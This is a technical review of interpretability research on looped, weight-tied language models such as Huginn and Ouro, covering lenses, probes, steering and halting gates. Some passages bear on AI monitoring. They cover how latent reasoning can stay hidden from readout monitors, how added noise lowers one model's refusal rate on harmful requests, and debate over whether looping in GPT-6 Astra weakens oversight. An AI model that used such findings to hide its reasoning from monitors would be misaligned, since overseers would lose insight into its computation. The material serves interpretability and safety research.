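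Without injection, the residual connection carries the state forward unchanged, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1. With injection, A is the half of the learned combining matrix that multiplies the state. Blayney and colleagues prove that the usual random initial weights give A a spectral radius below 1 in very wide models. The radius is close to σ√D, where σ is the standard deviation of those weights and D is the number of dimensions in the state. For Xavier initialisation, a common scheme, it is about 0.82. Injection also keeps the prompt available. If A shrank the state at every loop and the input were not added back, the linear part would gradually lose the input.

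In trained models, the spectral radius was 0.48 for retrofitted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 for two other retrofitted models, and 0.24 for Huginn. At 0.48 per loop, about 2.5% of the starting state would remain after five loops. The equation doesn't hold for models that normalise the residual stream, including Huginn and Ouro, so Huginn's value is harder to interpret.

Even in the other models, the condition applies only to the linear part. If A were 0.5 and R added 0.8 times the state, each loop would multiply the state by 1.3, so the state would grow. If A were 1 and R subtracted half the state, the state would converge. A more complete test uses the derivative of the whole block, including R. Blayney and colleagues computed this derivative for untrained models with the standard layer design and found that injection brought the magnitudes of its eigenvalues below 1.

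They also compared untrained 12-layer blocks that used the normalisation schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models. None was stable without injection. Most became stable when injection was added, but Ouro's scheme did not, so adding injection to Ouro might not be enough to make it converge.

### Testing stability on its own

Published results suggest that convergence helps when a model runs more loops than it did in training. With the extra loops, Ouro gets worse, while Huginn's performance stays level or improves. But the two models also differ in size, training data and block length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of convergence.

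Blayney and colleagues therefore trained 140-million-parameter versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0, replaced the matrix A. The number of loops varied during training, averaging eight and never exceeding 16. The researchers then tested the models with up to 128 loops.

With ρ = 1.0, the residual stream kept growing, and perplexity rose once the model ran more than 16 loops. The model's Mixing Scores, which measure how widely attention spreads at each layer, also drifted from their values at loop 16. With ρ = 0.25, the scores stayed close to those values and perplexity remained steady. These results are much stronger evidence than the comparison of Ouro and Huginn, although they come from one small design.

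The stable models tolerated the extra loops, but their perplexity didn't keep improving. A model that has reached a fixed point can't improve its answer with another loop, even if the answer is wrong. Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether such convergence helps or restricts reasoning.

### What repeats in each loop

Blayney and colleagues report that each loop often goes through stages of inference similar to those of an entire non-looped model. They correlated a looped model's Mixing Scores through its prelude, one loop and its coda with those of a non-looped model at the same relative depths. The average correlation was 0.89 for retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro, but −0.24 for Huginn.

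The two highest correlations are less impressive than they look, partly because they include layers outside the loop. In retrofitted Llama, eight of the 14 layers in each comparison belong to the prelude and coda, whose scores are the same whichever loop is in the middle. Retrofitted Llama was also made from Llama 3.2 1B, the model it is compared with. Its prelude and coda perform the first and last stages, and the loop repeats only the middle ones. In Parcae, the prelude and coda supply 12 of the 18 layers.

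Ouro's lower correlation is better evidence that a loop can go through all the stages, because Ouro has no layers outside its looped block and learned to loop from scratch. This is also why the early layers of its later loops have to move the state back out of the form that decodes to a next token. Ouro's block contains many of the prediction and suppression neurons that adjust token scores, so these neurons run in every loop. In the other models, they are mostly in the coda, which runs once.

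Blayney and colleagues tested whether these repeated stages result from Ouro's training, which trains the model to predict after every loop. They trained small models that always ran four loops, computing the loss only after the last one. Similar stages still appeared within each loop. Adding input injection made the final loop more like an ordinary model but the earlier loops less like one.

A model's training history can also affect how often stages repeat within a loop. The developers of Ouro 2.6B made its 48-layer block by duplicating the 24 layers of the smaller Ouro partway through training. Each half of the larger block goes through the same stages, so they occur twice per loop.

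Huginn is the main exception, and Blayney and colleagues attribute this to its lack of massive activations. They tested the idea in retrofitted Llama by removing the output of the MLP that creates these activations, and the model's stages no longer resembled those of ordinary Llama. This supports their explanation, although the change also removes anything else the MLP computes.

Huginn still provides some of the best evidence for refinement across loops. Linear probes trained to answer multiple-choice science questions from its states became much more accurate over roughly the first ten loops, then levelled off. Each virtual layer had its own probe, so part of the improvement could come from the answer becoming easier for a linear probe to read. Across all four models, the entropy of the decoded next-token predictions didn't fall meaningfully from loop to loop, so looping didn't generally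 make the predictions more confident. However, predictions can become more accurate without becoming more confident.

### Why layer order can matter more

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, found that swapping two layers does considerable harm in a model that loops its whole network, which suggests that looping does not make all the layers do similar work. They trained several models with about 1.7 billion parameters at full size, each running 24 virtual layers. One had 24 separate layers, a second ran a block of four layers six times, and a third ran four prelude layers, then a four-layer block four times, then four coda layers.

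Swapping a single layer in the middle of the model reduced accuracy considerably more in the fully looped model than in the ordinary model or the one with a prelude and coda, which were about equally robust. The tests were predicting the last word of a passage and tracking the values of variables.

This is consistent with weight tying, because different layers inside the block compute different functions. A fully looped model also has to read the input, process it and produce an output with only four sets of weights, so its layers may have to specialise more. A prelude can read the input and a coda can produce the output, leaving the loop with middle-stage work that depends less on the order of the layers.

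The number of weights could also explain the difference, because the model with a prelude and coda has twelve sets of layer weights and the fully looped model has four. A model that runs a block of twelve layers twice is a fairer comparison, because it also has twelve sets but no prelude or coda.

Other measurements by Kapl and colleagues suggest that layers within a block have different roles. Attention's contribution to the residual stream, relative to the stream's size, rose and fell every four layers. The looped models' intermediate predictions also differed from their final ones until later in the network than the ordinary model's did. Looping thus seems to spread the computation over more of the layers, instead of leaving the later ones to make minor corrections.

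The extra computation improved scores on simple reasoning tests. A four-layer model scored 16.6% when it ran its layers once and 33.8% when it was trained to run them six times, close to the 34.6% of the ordinary 24-layer model. The looped model was further behind on factual questions without supporting text, scoring 15.1% compared with the ordinary model's 18.6%. A likely reason is that repeating layers adds computation but no room to store facts.

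Kapl and colleagues also studied "depth-grown" models, which start shallow and gain layers during training. Each new layer begins as a copy of a middle layer and then trains separately. Repeating a block of four middle layers in the finished model sometimes doubled its accuracy on a word-copying task, although the model had never trained with loops. Repeating layers rarely helped the ordinary model. Layers that began as copies may have stayed similar enough in function for repetition to help. The first repetition brought most of the gain, and more than two repetitions often made the results worse.

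### One set of weights can perform different steps

Loops with tied weights can perform different operations because each loop receives a different state. Similarly, a single function that halves even numbers and adds 1 to odd numbers halves 8 but adds 1 to 9.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, showed this with small models that follow arrows around a ten-node graph. The models had to name the node eight steps from the start and were trained only on the final answer. In one eight-loop model, the decoded node moved about one step per loop for some inputs and about two for others. In a six-loop model, it moved at an irregular pace. When run for more loops, both models usually stayed on the final node.

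To test whether the entering state controls the step size, the researchers froze the six-loop model and trained an affine map to adjust its state after it had reached its answer, before one more loop. With a map trained for one step, the model moved to the next node in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without the map. With another map, it moved two steps in 98.2% of cases. The maps treated each token separately and couldn't look up the next node in the rest of the prompt, so the frozen loop must have done this.

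The difference between one-step and two-step runs lay largely in attention. When Wu and colleagues copied the second layer's attention weights from two-step runs into one-step runs, the share of two-step answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying in the other direction raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. They had chosen models that already showed both step sizes, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. But an experiment with a fine-tuned Ouro 2.6B gave a similar result. Attention weights from steered runs were enough to produce 248 correct answers out of 256, while the unsteered model produced none.

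Training determines which steps a loop can perform. In each of five pairs of models, the researchers gave one model feedback on every step and the other only on the final answer. With fitted maps, the models given feedback on every step could take one step every time but two steps in only 13.2% of cases. Those given feedback only on the final answer could take one step in 66.5% of cases and two steps in 50.5%. The maps therefore appear to select from operations that the model has already learned.

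*Inside the Loop* found that the pace also depends on how many loops the model has. On a similar task with eight steps, a model with sixteen short loops took about one step per loop in two of the three training runs that the researchers examined, while a model with four loops took several steps per loop. An ordinary 32-layer model could also learn the task, but in a four-step example, probes found no node beyond the starting one until layer 26. When the researchers added a loss at three intermediate layers, the nodes appeared more gradually, so the steps can be spread across layers without tied weights.

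A model that proceeds step by step like this can do useful work in every loop without gradually improving an estimate of its answer. After three correct steps out of eight, the state decodes to the third node, but the loss on the final answer can be as high as it was at the start, so these steps don't count as progress toward the output as defined here.

### What keeps extra loops usable

The normalisation between Ouro's loops may keep its state under control. Viakhirev and colleagues tested this by removing it from all but the last loop, without changing any weights. They then tested Ouro 2.6B on evaluating logical circuits, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. At four loops, the number used in training, accuracy fell from 64.2% to zero because the model's most likely token was no longer one of the two possible answers.

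The state hadn't grown out of control, since its length stayed within about twice its value after one loop. A simpler explanation is that the later computation had learned to work with normalised states. If so, a model trained without the normalisation shouldn't need it. The researchers trained small models with and without it, using 16 random seeds for each design. All had a six-layer block and trained with four loops. This was their accuracy on the circuit task:

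| Loops when tested | Trained without normalisation between loops | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 96.3% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 77.2% |
| 16 | 98.1% | 61.8% |
| 32 | 93.2% | 58.4% |

Normalisation between loops therefore hurt performance when the models ran a different number of loops than in training. On a second task, following pointers, the gap was even wider at one loop (97.9% against 55.6%) but smaller beyond four loops. Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that a model has to run the kind of loop it trained with, but that doing so isn't enough to make extra loops safe.

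To find which part of the network depends on that agreement, they also removed the normalisation from small models trained with it, then retrained only the output layer and the normalisation just before it. This recovered about a third of the lost accuracy, and retraining the last layer of the block as well recovered all of it. A model's own layers can therefore fail when the form of the state they read changes, as can interpretability tools fitted to that state.

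These results seem to conflict with the Parcae experiment, because the models without normalisation did well even though their states grew almost fivefold. Growth can make later updates small relative to the state, so the prediction may settle while the state keeps growing. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but didn't measure the size of the updates. The two studies also used different tasks, and drift that would harm predictions of ordinary text may not harm short logical answers.

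### Which of the four properties looping produces

The answer depends on whether one compares the same layer in successive loops or neighbouring layers within one loop.

| Property | Same layer, successive loops | Neighbouring layers, one loop |
|---|---|---|
| Same function | Always | No |
| Small updates | In Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae once they converge | Not guaranteed, because large updates can cancel |
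| Shared space | In the same three models once they converge | Not guaranteed, because each layer has its own fixed point |
| Progress toward the output | Sometimes, as in Huginn's early loops | Often near the end of the model, but early layers reverse it in Ouro's later loops |

Only the first property follows from looping itself. Input injection and a contracting update make convergence more likely, but the normalisation scheme can prevent it. Ouro has neither input injection nor a stable normalisation scheme, and its states keep drifting.

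As a looped model converges, its states become nearly identical from one loop to the next, so the updates are almost automatically small and the loops share a representation space. A probe fitted to a layer in loop 30 should then work on the same layer in loop 31, but by that point the model has little left to compute. The loops that change the answer are mostly earlier ones, before the states converge, so a probe fitted to one of those loops may not work on the next.

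## How well layerwise tools work on looped models

Looped models have three features that should help a tool carry over from one loop to the next. They keep the residual form, so layers still add to a running state. Their weights are tied, so one tool for each layer of the block might work in every loop. And their training often pushes the state at the end of each loop towards a readable form. Ouro's training does this directly, with a loss after every loop. Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, was designed to run to any depth at test time. Its training does this indirectly by varying the number of loops, so the coda has to turn states from many different loops into predictions.

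Tied weights alone don't make a tool transferable, however. Suppose that the state is one number and each loop closes half of the remaining distance to 10, so that s becomes 5 + s/2. Starting from 2, three loops give 6, 8 and 9. A lens that predicts the final state has to stand in for all the loops that remain:

three loops left: 8.75 + s/8

one loop left: 5 + s/2

Each formula gives the correct result at its own loop. The first turns 2 into 9, and the second turns 8 into 9. The first would be wrong at the later loop, where it would turn 8 into 9.75. The lens needs a different correction at each loop because fewer loops remain, even though the block computes the same function every time. A lens that predicted only the state one loop later could use 5 + s/2 at every loop.

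### Numbering the layers and counting the parameters

Huginn has eight unique layers, but with 32 loops it runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 virtual layers, so a layer number alone is ambiguous. Including the loop number, as in "layer 2 of the block, loop 5", removes the ambiguity.

The ambiguity can also cause software mistakes. Researchers usually record states by attaching a function to a stored layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* warns that a standard recorder overwrites its result each time the layer runs, so it silently keeps only the last loop's state. The paper's software avoids this by presenting each execution as a separate layer.

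*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huginn's states have 5,280 dimensions. Each affine translator in a tuned lens for Huginn therefore has 5,280² + 5,280 parameters, or about 27.9 million.

| Design | Translators | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One per virtual layer, 32 loops | 132 | 3.68 billion |
| One per virtual layer, 64 loops | 260 | 7.25 billion |
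| One per unique layer | 8 | 223 million |
| One matrix per unique layer, one offset per virtual layer, 32 loops | 8 matrices, 132 offsets | 224 million |

The first design has more parameters than Huginn itself, which has 3.5 billion. The figures for the designs are all slightly too high, because the last layer doesn't need a translator. A translator shared by every loop would also get 32 training states from each token instead of one. The last design could correct any constant shift between loops with very few extra parameters. That might help a lot, since a constant supplied nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But these benefits only matter if the shared matrix gives accurate readings.

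### Decoding Huginn's arithmetic

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for signs that Huginn works through a problem step by step in its states, as other models do in words. They gave it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer without showing its working, and ran 16 loops. Huginn got only 19% right. After every virtual layer, the researchers decoded the state with both the logit lens and a "coda lens" that first runs the state through the two coda layers.

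Which lens worked depended on the layer. After the last of the block's four layers, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens were the beginnings of numbers, but almost none of the logit lens's were. For one such state, the coda lens gave "6", "5" and "7", while the logit lens gave "friendships" and "impulse". After the first layer, the logit lens gave many digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". With either lens, the rank of the eventual answer rose and fell in every loop instead of improving steadily.

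The coda lens shows this pattern because the coda was trained only on states from the end of a loop, not on the states after the other three layers. Varying the number of loops in training makes loop-end states readable with the coda, but not necessarily with the plain logit lens.

The logit lens's pattern is less certain. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* also applied the lens to Huginn with 16 loops. It found that the token the model went on to produce got its highest probability after the last layer of the block, where Lu and colleagues had found the worst readings, though that probability was only a few percent. Lu and colleagues decoded the position just before an arithmetic answer, whereas the later study averaged over replies to eight chat prompts. A lens may therefore work at a layer on one kind of text and fail there on another, so researchers should check it on the task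 they want to study.

To look for intermediate steps, Lu and colleagues selected 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, these are 6 and 7. If the model worked in steps, the 6 should rise in the ranking first and the 7 later. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer usually ranked higher. In most examples, the order reversed at around loop 6, and the researchers left this reversal for later work.

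Lu and colleagues used the word "the" as their baseline for this test. A digit that plays no part in the problem would be a better baseline, because every digit should rise once the model starts to predict a number. Without that control, the early rise of the intermediate result isn't evidence that the model computed it. The lack of a clear order also isn't strong evidence against step-by-step computation, which Lu and colleagues say their tools may have missed.

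More loops also helped little with harder problems. On GSM8K without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, then stayed about the same up to 256. When the model could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% under the same strict scoring. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) points out that work of this kind examines a pretrained generalist model. Nobody knows which steps such a model should take, so it is hard to tell whether the lens or the model has failed.

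### Why later studies found readable answers

Two later studies of Huginn are more encouraging. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, the write-up of a 30-hour research sprint by von Busch (2026), found little of interest with the plain logit lens but readable results with the coda. In one example, the model computed 732 + 359 = 1,091. The decoded third digit was "0" through loop 22 and the correct "9" after that, so the model would have answered incorrectly with only 16 loops.

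Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, ran Huginn for 30 loops on 260 multiple-choice questions and decoded the state through the coda after each loop. They repeated every question with 25 random orderings of the four options. At first the probability was spread over the options, then one took the lead. In 32% of cases, another option later overtook it, and both led for at least three consecutive loops. When the question was what kind of animal a starfish is, "fish" led first, followed by "echinoderm". Predictions also took longer to stabilise when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

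Cui and Ye describe the switches as directed error correction. In 72% of cases, the abandoned option was the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question. They compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so the chance rate should be one third. The 72% is still well above that. However, only 52% of switches ended at the correct answer. Cases with a switch were 34% more accurate than those without, but they may have involved different questions, so this doesn't show that switching caused the higher accuracy.

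These results are consistent with Lu and colleagues' findings. Both teams found that the coda gives sensible readings at the end of a loop, but they looked for different things. Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results, such as the 6 in 2 × 3 + 1. Cui and Ye tracked the probabilities of four possible answers, so they could see an answer change but not any intermediate results that led to it. A model could revise its answer several times without representing intermediate results as tokens.

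A model can also answer multi-step questions while its intermediate results stay hidden from the lens. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a looped model with 30 million parameters to follow chains of up to ten invented facts. The correct answer typically ranked first after one loop for a single fact and after four loops for ten, but decoding with the output matrix never revealed the intermediate items in the chain. When the answer reached first place, its lead over the best wrong answer typically jumped by six to ten points in a single loop, so a monitor using this readout would have given almost no warning. The result comes from one small model, and Lam-Muir notes that another study was able to decode intermediate items, so readability seems to depend on training.

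### Eight models at the end of each loop

Olszowiec and colleagues applied five kinds of analysis to eight looped models: four versions of Ouro (including two tuned for reasoning), Huginn, Parcae, LoopUS (a looped conversion of Qwen3 1.7B) and Rec-OLMo (a conversion of OLMo 2). They measured whether each token's state settled, when its top prediction stopped changing, which loop predicted best, whether attention heads changed roles, and how the model responded to random noise. They read predictions only at the end of each loop, using the model's own output layers, so they didn't have to fit any tools.

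| | Base Ouro models | LoopUS | Huginn | Parcae and Rec-OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input injection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens whose states settle | 10–19% (1.4B), 93–96% (2.6B) | Nearly all | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| Answer tokens fixed after one loop | 76–89% | 33% | 33% | 76–89% |
| Accuracy in predicting the prompt | Peaks at loop 3 or 4 | Level after loop 2 | Rises until about loop 10 | Small early gain, then level |
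| Noise that breaks the answers | Four times the size of the state | Four times | Not even fifty times | Not even fifty times |

A state counted as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first. This is a weaker condition than reaching a fixed point, and a settled state can still change its prediction. Huginn's top prediction changed about 1.5 times per token on average, although its states almost always settled.

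In most models, the extra loops rarely changed the answer. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73–88% of the total change in the output probabilities came after the top token was fixed. A loop-by-loop readout of these models would therefore show the same token several times, usually with growing confidence. In Huginn, however, it took until loops 8 to 11 of 16 for 90% of answer tokens to be fixed. Much of the work on looped models uses Huginn, so its gradual changes may mislead readers about other designs.

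A looped model's predictions can move closer to its final prediction while becoming less accurate. On most datasets, the two reasoning-tuned Ouro models predicted the next token of the prompt best after one or two loops, then became less accurate. A tuned lens for these models would learn to match the final prediction, so it would learn to change the better early predictions into worse ones. For 3–11% of prompt tokens in the eight models, the last loop's prediction was wrong but at least one earlier loop's was right. However, a majority vote over loops was never more accurate than the best single loop.

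The results on attention heads support using one description per unique layer. For each head in the last layer of the block, the researchers computed eight statistics of where it attended. Depending on the model, a head's statistics changed between loops by 2–44% of the typical difference between two heads, so heads stayed recognisable. A label such as "attends to the previous token" that fits a head in loop 1 probably still fits it in loop 4. However, these statistics are broad averages, and Wu and colleagues found that changes in one layer's attention weights could determine whether a loop took one step or two.

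Scores can also change a lot without affecting the answer. Suppose the leading answer has a score of 5 and the runner-up has 3. If the next loop adds 4 to both, the leader stays ahead, but a smaller change that adds 2.5 to the runner-up alone puts the runner-up ahead. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) develops this idea into a test of when the remaining updates can no longer change the answer. In Huginn and Ouro 1.4B, taking account of the direction of the updates and each competitor's distance from the leader identified this point earlier by 22.5–34.4% of the total depth. The test requires the scores from every loop, so a model can't use it to decide when to stop.

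### What halting gates show about readable states

Some looped models learn when to stop. A halting gate reads the state after each loop and estimates the probability that the model should stop there. The gate uses the same weights in every loop, so it is in effect a probe shared across loops. If e_t is the probability of stopping at loop t for a model that has not stopped earlier, the overall probability of stopping at loop t is

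q_t = e_t × (1 − e_1) × … × (1 − e_(t−1))

and the last loop takes whatever probability remains. With three loops, e_1 = 0.2 and e_2 = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

Training usually also weights each loop's loss by q_t. In this example, the first loop gets only a fifth of the weight, so training does less to make its state readable. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) separated q_t's two roles in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*. They trained small models with up to six loops on modular arithmetic, either with a gate or with fixed loss weights that gave the first loop 30%. The fixed-weight models had no gate, so the researchers stopped them when the leading answer was far enough ahead of the runner-up.

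The models with fixed weights reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.4 loops and 99% with about 1.6. With the same target weights for the loops, models with a simple linear gate needed 2.8 loops for 95%, models with a more flexible gate needed 3.6, and neither reached 98%. The researchers then froze trained models and fitted new gates to them, to test whether the problem was in the gate or the states. New gates worked well on the states of a model with fixed weights but did not improve results on the states of a model trained with a gate. A readout can therefore fail because training has made the intermediate states less useful, and a better readout won't fix that.

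The results for Ouro are closer. Across two model sizes and six benchmarks, the best simple rule was more accurate than Ouro's own gate in five of twelve comparisons, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Many of the differences were small, and each came from a single run. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro's gate ended computation three to four loops after the top token stopped changing. Some of this delay may be unavoidable, because they could identify that point only from the results of all the later loops, which a gate doesn't have when it stops.

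### Lenses inside the loop

Looped models are easiest to read at the ends of loops. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found that in Ouro 2.6B, the logit lens's top token matched the final one up to 92% of the time at the end of a loop, but only 71% of the time one layer before the end of the last loop. Elsewhere within a loop, the lens identified the token the model produced only 1–7% of the time. The paper also fitted Jacobian lenses throughout Ouro 2.6B and Huginn, and it comes closest to testing transfer between loops.

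The researchers first fitted every lens to predict the model's final state. In the first three of Ouro's four loops, these lenses returned only punctuation. Lenses fitted to predict the state at the end of the current loop revealed meaningful content. On a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", they showed words such as "footwear" in loop 1 and "Italy" from loop 2 onwards. But when the researchers used the average derivatives to carry a state from loop 2 into loop 3, "Italy" disappeared, although the states in both loops contained it. They attribute this to Ouro turning the state into something close to a token prediction at the end of each loop, which the next loop then encodes again nonlinearly. In Huginn, a lens worked only within about two loops of the state it was fitted to predict.

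The researchers also compared the lens matrices themselves. For two Huginn lenses, one aimed at the end of loop 8 and the other at the end of loop 12, matrices the same distance from their targets had a cosine similarity of 0.9991. When the lenses were misaligned by one loop, the similarity fell to 0.43. In Ouro, the average similarity was 0.885 at equal distances and 0.716 at unequal ones. When all the lenses were aimed at the final state, two lenses for the same Ouro layer in different loops were no more alike than other pairs. This matches the half-distance example, where a correction transfers if the amount of remaining computation stays the same.

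The comparison doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that a lens fitted in one loop transfers to the others, and does so exactly in Huginn. Two matrices of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.9991 still differ by about 4% of their size, and the difference could be concentrated in a few important directions. Each lens also works only near its target, so these two lenses give useful readings only around loops 7–8 and 11–12, when most of Huginn's predictions have settled or nearly settled. Comparing the lenses for loops 2 and 3 would be a harder test.

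Uneven lens coverage can also create a false trend. With lenses for only four of Huginn's loops, concepts seemed to accumulate with depth, but the number of readable concepts stayed roughly level through the middle loops once every loop had a lens. The apparent accumulation came from differences in how far each state was from its nearest lens.

### Probes, autoencoders and steering

The linear probes in Blayney and colleagues' work and in *Inside the Loop* don't test whether a probe fitted in one loop works in another, because each probe only has to work at the depth where it was fitted.

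None of the decoding studies above trained a sparse autoencoder. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* comes closest, describing each state as a combination of a few directions chosen from a set with one lens direction per vocabulary token. The output matrix and the lens fix that set, whereas an autoencoder would learn its own features. Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer autoencoder could easily be adapted by training it on one layer's states from every loop. If most features were active in only one loop, the loops would be using different directions despite sharing weights. If the loop in which a feature was active depended on the token, as the layer did in Pythia, a dictionary fitted to a single loop would miss some of that feature's activity.

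The same study also tested steering by replacing one concept with another partway through a question, such as one country with another, and counting how often the answer changed to match. In Ouro, the replacement worked in 38% of trials when maintained through loops 2 to 4, but in only 21% when made in loop 2 alone. In the failed loop-2 trials, the new answer typically rose to seventh place by the end of that loop, then fell to 44th as the later loops restored the original. A replacement in loop 4 alone worked in 25% of trials. No later loop could undo it, but by then the original answer already ranked first and was harder to displace.

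In Huginn, a replacement near the end of the last group of loops worked as well as one maintained through three groups, but a replacement in the previous group alone worked only 3% of the time. Input injection probably explains this. When the researchers swapped the injected prompt for another after loop 12, the model answered the new prompt in every trial, so the injected input soon replaces the state's earlier contents. Random noise in Huginn's starting state has little effect for the same reason. A steering vector added once, early in the loop, would probably fade too.

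In Ouro, removing a single concept direction in loop 2 gave a similar result, leaving all 42 originally correct answers unchanged. But removing the ten directions that best described each state left only 6 of the 42 correct, while removing ten directions for random tokens did little harm. Someone who tried only the single direction might have missed that the later loops had repaired the damage, and concluded that loop 2 doesn't matter.

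Steering experiments also need to control for the size of the steering vector, especially in models without input injection. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the starting state at the last token of the prompt. When the noise had twice the norm of the state, Ouro 1.4B refused 25% of harmful or sensitive requests instead of 73%, although it still wrote fluent text. In many of the new answers, the model misread the request. A steering vector with that norm could therefore appear to control refusal even if its direction were unrelated to refusal.

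### How to test transfer between loops

A direct test would start with one layer of the block and fit a separate tool to its states in each loop. Let loss(a, b) be the error of the tool fitted in loop a when it reads states from loop b. The penalty for transfer is

penalty(a, b) = loss(a, b) − loss(b, b)

Unlike the transfer penalty of Belrose and colleagues, this one subtracts the error of the tool fitted to the target states, so it isn't distorted if later states are easier to read. For a lens, the researcher should run the test twice, first with the lens predicting the final state and then with it predicting the state at the end of the current loop. If only the second version transfers, the loops encode information in a similar way but differ in how much computation remains.

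The choice of loops matters even more, because success after convergence, when the states barely differ, proves little. For a linear probe with weights w,

change in score ≤ (length of w) × (distance between the two states)

If w has length 1 and the states differ by 0.001, the score can't change by more than 0.001, whatever the model is doing. In the half-distance example, the formulas for one and three remaining loops differ by 0.75 at a state of 8, but by less than 0.004 at 9.99. Neither the similar scores nor the similar formula results are evidence that the model uses the same code while it is still computing the answer. The test should therefore compare early loops and report how far the states moved between them.

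It should also report results separately for tokens whose predictions changed. Suppose the answer is already fixed for 85% of tokens, and a transferred probe is always right on these but guesses between two options on the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 92.5%, even though it did no better than chance on the tokens where the later loop made a difference. As a control, the researcher could apply the original probe to the state from loop a. If that predicts the contents of loop b equally well, the transferred probe hasn't detected anything new.

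Next, the researcher could use a direction fitted in loop a to edit the state in loop b, and compare the effect with that of loop b's own direction and a random direction of the same length. Ouro can restore deleted content, so the researcher should test the edit in loop b alone and then in loop b and every later loop. If only the repeated edit works, the direction may well transfer, with later loops undoing the single edit.

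Finally, a comparison with an ordinary model of equal depth would show whether tied weights helped. In a model with a four-layer block, moving a probe to the next loop moves it by four virtual layers. The fair comparison is to move a probe by four layers in a model without shared weights, at a similar relative depth and where the states change by a similar amount. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* compared Huginn, run for 68 virtual layers, with a 64-layer Qwen model. But the Qwen model has 27 billion parameters, nearly eight times as many as Huginn, and was trained differently. The 24-layer models that Kapl and colleagues trained, with and without loops, would be a better pair.

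Testing the probe on the next layer in the block would also be informative. If the probe transferred to the same layer four steps later but not to the next layer, simple copying through the residual stream couldn't explain the result. This would be strong evidence that each layer has its own code, which recurs in every loop.

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

In its report on looping in GPT-6 Astra, The Information compared OpenAI's approach to the one behind Huginn. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI responded that Astra's hidden serial depth was not much greater than GPT-4's, apparently less than twice as great. Serial depth is the number of computations a model must perform one after another before it produces a token. Tomek Korbak, also at OpenAI, and others made similar statements, from which one outside observer guessed that Astra runs three or four loops. The lens, probe and steering results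 for looped models all come from open models much smaller than Astra.

The pseudonymous writer thebes argued that looping itself was not the problem, because a 32-layer model run twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. This must be right in one sense, since stacking two copies of the 32 layers gives an ordinary 64-layer network that computes exactly the same outputs. A researcher can then fit a separate tool to each of the 64 layers and ignore the shared weights. Some observers expect the looped model to be slightly easier to inspect, since sharing weights restricts what it can compute.

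One reply is that the comparison should hold the number of parameters fixed instead of the depth. A 32-layer model run twice does more hidden computation than the same model run once, and looping adds this depth without adding parameters. Another commenter argued that looped models can learn some operations that ordinary ones can't, which would make monitoring harder. At equal depth, an ordinary model can compute anything a looped one can, because every looped model is also an ordinary model with repeated weights. But training might produce different solutions when the weights are tied, and those solutions could be harder to inspect even though fewer are available.

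The most practical objection is that the number of loops may change. A developer can't add layers to a finished 64-layer model without further training, but some looped models can run more loops than they usually did in training. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worried that OpenAI might have trained Astra for many loops and limited the number only in use, or that other developers might go further. Researchers would then have to apply tools fitted to two loops to a third, where the states could differ from any the tools were fitted to. If the number of loops stays at two, researchers can fit a tool to every virtual layer and don't need tools to transfer between loops.
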